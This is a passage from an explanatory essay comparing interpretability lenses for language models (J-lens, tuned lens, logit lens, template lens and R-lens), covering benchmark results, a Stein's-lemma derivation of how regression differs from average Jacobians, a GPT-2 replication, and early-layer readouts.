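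A larger test used six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, and measured how highly each lens ranked that concept. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and for passages that hint at a concept, and larger for translation, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in two of the sets, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

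This test favors the J-lens, because a lens that predicted the output perfectly would fail it. When Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how well each lens matched the model's next-token probabilities, the order reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. They consider this "a feature rather than a defect", which is reasonable if the aim is to see intermediate steps.

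On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. This difference is partly by construction, since the J-lens picks directions for their average effect on the output.

In a second, more convincing intervention, the researchers swapped one intermediate concept for another and checked whether the model gave the answer that belonged to the new concept. *J-Space* describes a separate example in which replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded substantially more often with J-lens directions than with the others in all three model sizes tested.

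### The case against regression

Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output and describe its training objective as "correlational rather than causal". An outside researcher gave a fuller explanation in a public review of the paper that Anthropic had invited.

The reviewer treats the tuned lens as a linear regression from intermediate to final vectors. If an intermediate vector represents basketball, the regression gives the best guess of the final vector, including related concepts that later layers usually compute. But someone interpreting the vector wants to know what it contains now. The Jacobian gives the effect on the final vector of a tiny increase in "basketball" while the model processes an arbitrary prompt. The reviewer argues that so small an increase doesn't change the nonlinear parts of the network, so it doesn't trigger the further processing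 that a strong "basketball" signal would.

The first half of this argument is right, but the second needs an extra condition. A derivative includes the effect of all later processing that responds in proportion to the change. If a later layer always adds half a unit of "Chicago" for each unit of "basketball", the Jacobian and the regression both give a slope of 0.5.

The average Jacobian and the regression slope differ when later processing has a threshold and the concept is rare. Suppose the strength of "basketball", h, is 3 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the rest, and a later layer adds ReLU(h − 2) to "Chicago". The derivative is 1 in the contexts about basketball and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.01. The regression slope is 0.33, because the output rises from 0 to 1 as h rises from 0 to 3. The J-lens would therefore barely show "Chicago", as the reviewer expects.

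If h were standard normal instead, both slopes would be 0.023, because Stein's lemma makes them equal however sharp the threshold is. The reviewer's argument about tiny changes therefore depends on activations not being normally distributed. Non-normal activations are plausible for concepts that are absent from most texts, and the resulting problem resembles the earlier one with yes-or-no inputs.

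### The effect of omitted vectors

Even with normally distributed activations, average Jacobians and linear regression can give different results, because the final vector depends on more than one position. The derivation below uses Stein's lemma and is not a result from Gurnee and colleagues' paper.

Let h be the intermediate vector at the position of interest, and let u contain the vectors at all the other relevant positions in the same layer. Together they determine the final vector, y = F(h, u). Let J be the average of ∂F/∂h and K the average of ∂F/∂u. If h and u are jointly normal, Stein's lemma gives

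Cov(y, h) = J Var(h) + K Cov(u, h)

A regression of y on h alone has the slope matrix W = Cov(y, h) Var(h)⁻¹. Substituting the first equation gives

W = J + KB, where B = Cov(u, h) Var(h)⁻¹

B contains the slopes from regressing the omitted vectors on h. The regression therefore returns the average Jacobian plus the effect of whatever part of the omitted vectors h predicts. Its coefficients equal the average Jacobian if the other positions have no effect on the output (K = 0) or don't vary with h (B = 0). Neither is likely in a language model, because neighbouring words are related and attention moves information between them.

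A small example shows how this could make a lens skip to the answer. Let h be the strength of "Mars" at one position, and let u be a number at another position that helps to produce "red". Both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.6. In the final vector,

"Mars" = 0.5h
"red" = 0.2h + u

| | Slope for "Mars" | Slope for "red" | Readout at h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Jacobian | 0.5 | 0.2 | "Mars" 1.0, "red" 0.4 |
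| Regression on h alone | 0.5 | 0.8 | "Mars" 1.0, "red" 1.6 |

The Jacobian ranks "Mars" first, while the regression ranks "red" first. The regression correctly gives the average of "red" as 1.6 when h is 2. It also predicts "red" better, with a mean squared error of 0.64, compared with 1 for the Jacobian's slope. But most of the regression's slope for "red" comes from the other position. Similarly, in the blood-marker example at the start, the marker predicted the cost of treatment only because the marker rose with the severity of the illness.

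Regression slopes differ from the average Jacobian mainly because they are estimated from how h varies in ordinary text, rather than from changing h in an experiment. A researcher could run such an experiment by adding independent, normally distributed noise to h, running the rest of the model, and using least squares to regress the final vector on the noise. The noise is unrelated to u, so B would be zero, and with small enough noise the slopes would equal the average Jacobian. Backpropagation gives the same result without the extra runs.

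Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use Stein's lemma to argue that the J-lens approximates the best linear readout. They prove that the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope for normally distributed activations, but they treat the final vector as a function of h alone. If that function is the average final vector at a given h, its derivative includes the changes in u that usually accompany a change in h, whereas the J-lens holds u fixed. The theorem is correct, but the J-lens equals the slope from a regression on h only if the term KB is zero.

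### What else separates the two lenses

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that Yan and colleagues rely on normality when a language model's activations are "notoriously non-Gaussian". A few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues recognise the problem and give an exact formula for the gap it causes, still with h as the only input:

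W − J = average of (y − ȳ) r(h)ᵀ

The vector ȳ is the average of y, and r(h) measures how far the slope of the log-density at h departs from that of a normal distribution. In experiments on the open model Qwen3-8B, this gap shrank as the intermediate layer got closer to the final one, and so did the error from using a straight line for a curved function.

They then add the squares of the two errors. This is not quite right, because one error is in the output and the other is in a slope, so the slope error first has to be weighted by the variance of the activations.

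The tuned lens also differs from least squares in its loss. It is trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output probabilities and the model's, which directly penalises it for outputting intermediate concepts. Suppose the model is about to output "red" and gives "Mars" a probability of almost zero. A lens that put half its probability on "Mars" and otherwise matched the model would add ln 2, or 0.69, to its loss, however strongly the vector represents Mars. The tuned lens could therefore output the answer instead of the intermediate concept even if no other position mattered.

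The targets also differ, since the tuned lens predicts only the next token, while the J-lens averages effects on the current and all later positions. Gurnee and colleagues call their results fairly consistent across versions of the J-lens, including versions restricted to the current position. The reviewer concluded from the same comparisons that the restricted versions only mildly outperform the logit lens. If so, much of the J-lens's advantage in these tests comes from including later positions rather than from using derivatives. A fairer test of Jacobians against regression would use the same target for both.

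Omitted vectors are also a poor explanation for the tuned lens in early layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its fitted matrix was close to the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, and without the fitted constant its readouts were almost the same as the logit lens's. Its improvement over the logit lens there therefore comes from adding the same constant for every input. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in these layers, which goes too far because the identity passes the input through. Training normally starts from the identity, so some of these matrices may not have moved far enough to reach the best fit.

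A better example of regression is the template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for words that span several tokens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that the word would naturally complete. The researchers averaged the intermediate vectors at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for other words, and multiplied the difference by the inverse covariance matrix, with a small ridge penalty. Up to scale, this is essentially a ridge regression that predicts from the vector whether the word comes next.

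On single-token concepts, the template lens did about as well as the J-lens. In one set of two-step questions, it was slightly worse at finding concepts and somewhat better at swapping them, and in another set the opposite was true. So a regression can nearly match an average Jacobian. This may be because Claude varied the topic and style of the passages for each word, which should weaken the usual correlations between the word and its surroundings.

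The template lens still sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that adding causal measurements would help. They also note that Stein's lemma doesn't apply exactly, because the activations are not Gaussian and the probability of the word depends on more than this one vector. The second reason is the omitted-vector problem.

### Effects that average out

The J-lens misses a direction that raises a token's score in some contexts and lowers it equally in others, because the effects cancel in the average. The same cancellation affected average sensitivities in the earlier simulations.

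Ostrow and colleagues express the size of a direction's effect in J as its average effect in individual cases, multiplied by two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and the other across contexts. The J-lens therefore favours directions with large, steady effects, such as the topic of a document. They also found that the average Jacobian in four open models looked unlike the individual Jacobians that went into it.

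Averaging over every pair of positions may also add noise. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians in Qwen3-8B. When they rebuilt the J-lens from only the largest 20% of Jacobians, a correct intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens in an average of 22.1 places, up from 18.7. Keeping only the largest 1% lowered the average to 16.5. On two-step questions, every version that kept only the largest Jacobians did slightly worse than the original.

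### A failed replication

In one independent test on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token in almost every layer tested. It was worse in all 11 layers tested in the version with 124 million parameters, and in 22 of 23 in the version with 355 million. In the remaining layer, the two lenses' median ranks differed by only one place.

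The code was probably not at fault. Replacing J with the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives agreed with finite differences. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, which can have unusually large activations, improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did much better.

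The next-token result is consistent with the original paper, which also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens on that measure. More worryingly, at layer 9 of the smaller model, the J-lens was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, even though it averages over later positions. Neither test measured whether the J-lens finds unspoken intermediate concepts, and a model as small as GPT-2 may compute few of them. The results are therefore a good reason not to use the J-lens as a general predictor, but they are weak evidence about how well it serves its main purpose.

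The reviewer's team had more success with Qwen 3.6 27B, reproducing several of the original findings with a J-lens based on only 25 prompts.

### Early layers and the R-lens

J-lens readouts are mostly incoherent in roughly the first third of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that they are informative from about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack concepts that could be put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

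The R-lens is an attempt to find out. It averages derivatives in the same way but changes how the software calculates them. Like Golden's detached Jacobian, it treats the size that each normalisation divides by and the nonlinear factor in each gated activation as constants. It also halves the derivative with respect to each of the two quantities that a gate multiplies.

The R-lens's developers compared it with the J-lens on several open models. The R-lens found more intermediate concepts in all but the smallest models, and its lead grew with model size. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it showed "Japan" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. In nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions did. So at least some early layers contain readable concepts that the J-lens misses. *J-lens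 / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, so others can check the comparison.

The developers attribute the improvement to smaller errors in the backward pass. But the ordinary derivatives were already exact, so "errors" can't mean wrong sensitivities. A likelier explanation is that both lenses multiply their matrix by the whole vector, and a sensitivity is often the wrong number to use for that. In the earlier example of the product x₁x₂, multiplying the sensitivities by the inputs gave twice the output, while the R-lens's halved derivatives give the output itself. For a normalisation, multiplying the true sensitivities by the inputs gives zero, because rescaling the input doesn't change the output. The R-lens's modified derivatives are closer to input-dependent weights, so the R-lens may read vectors better partly because these derivatives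 are less accurate as sensitivities.

### Missed concepts

The J-lens has one direction per token, so a concept without a single-token name may appear only in pieces. For a question whose intermediate step was photosynthesis, the J-lens could show at best "phot".

The reviewer expects any J-lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there, because averaging derivatives over ordinary text is a crude way to find a concept's direction. These errors probably matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing an inaccurate direction leaves part of the concept in place, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error. The reviewer therefore recommends the lens for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour, but is less confident about using it to confirm them.
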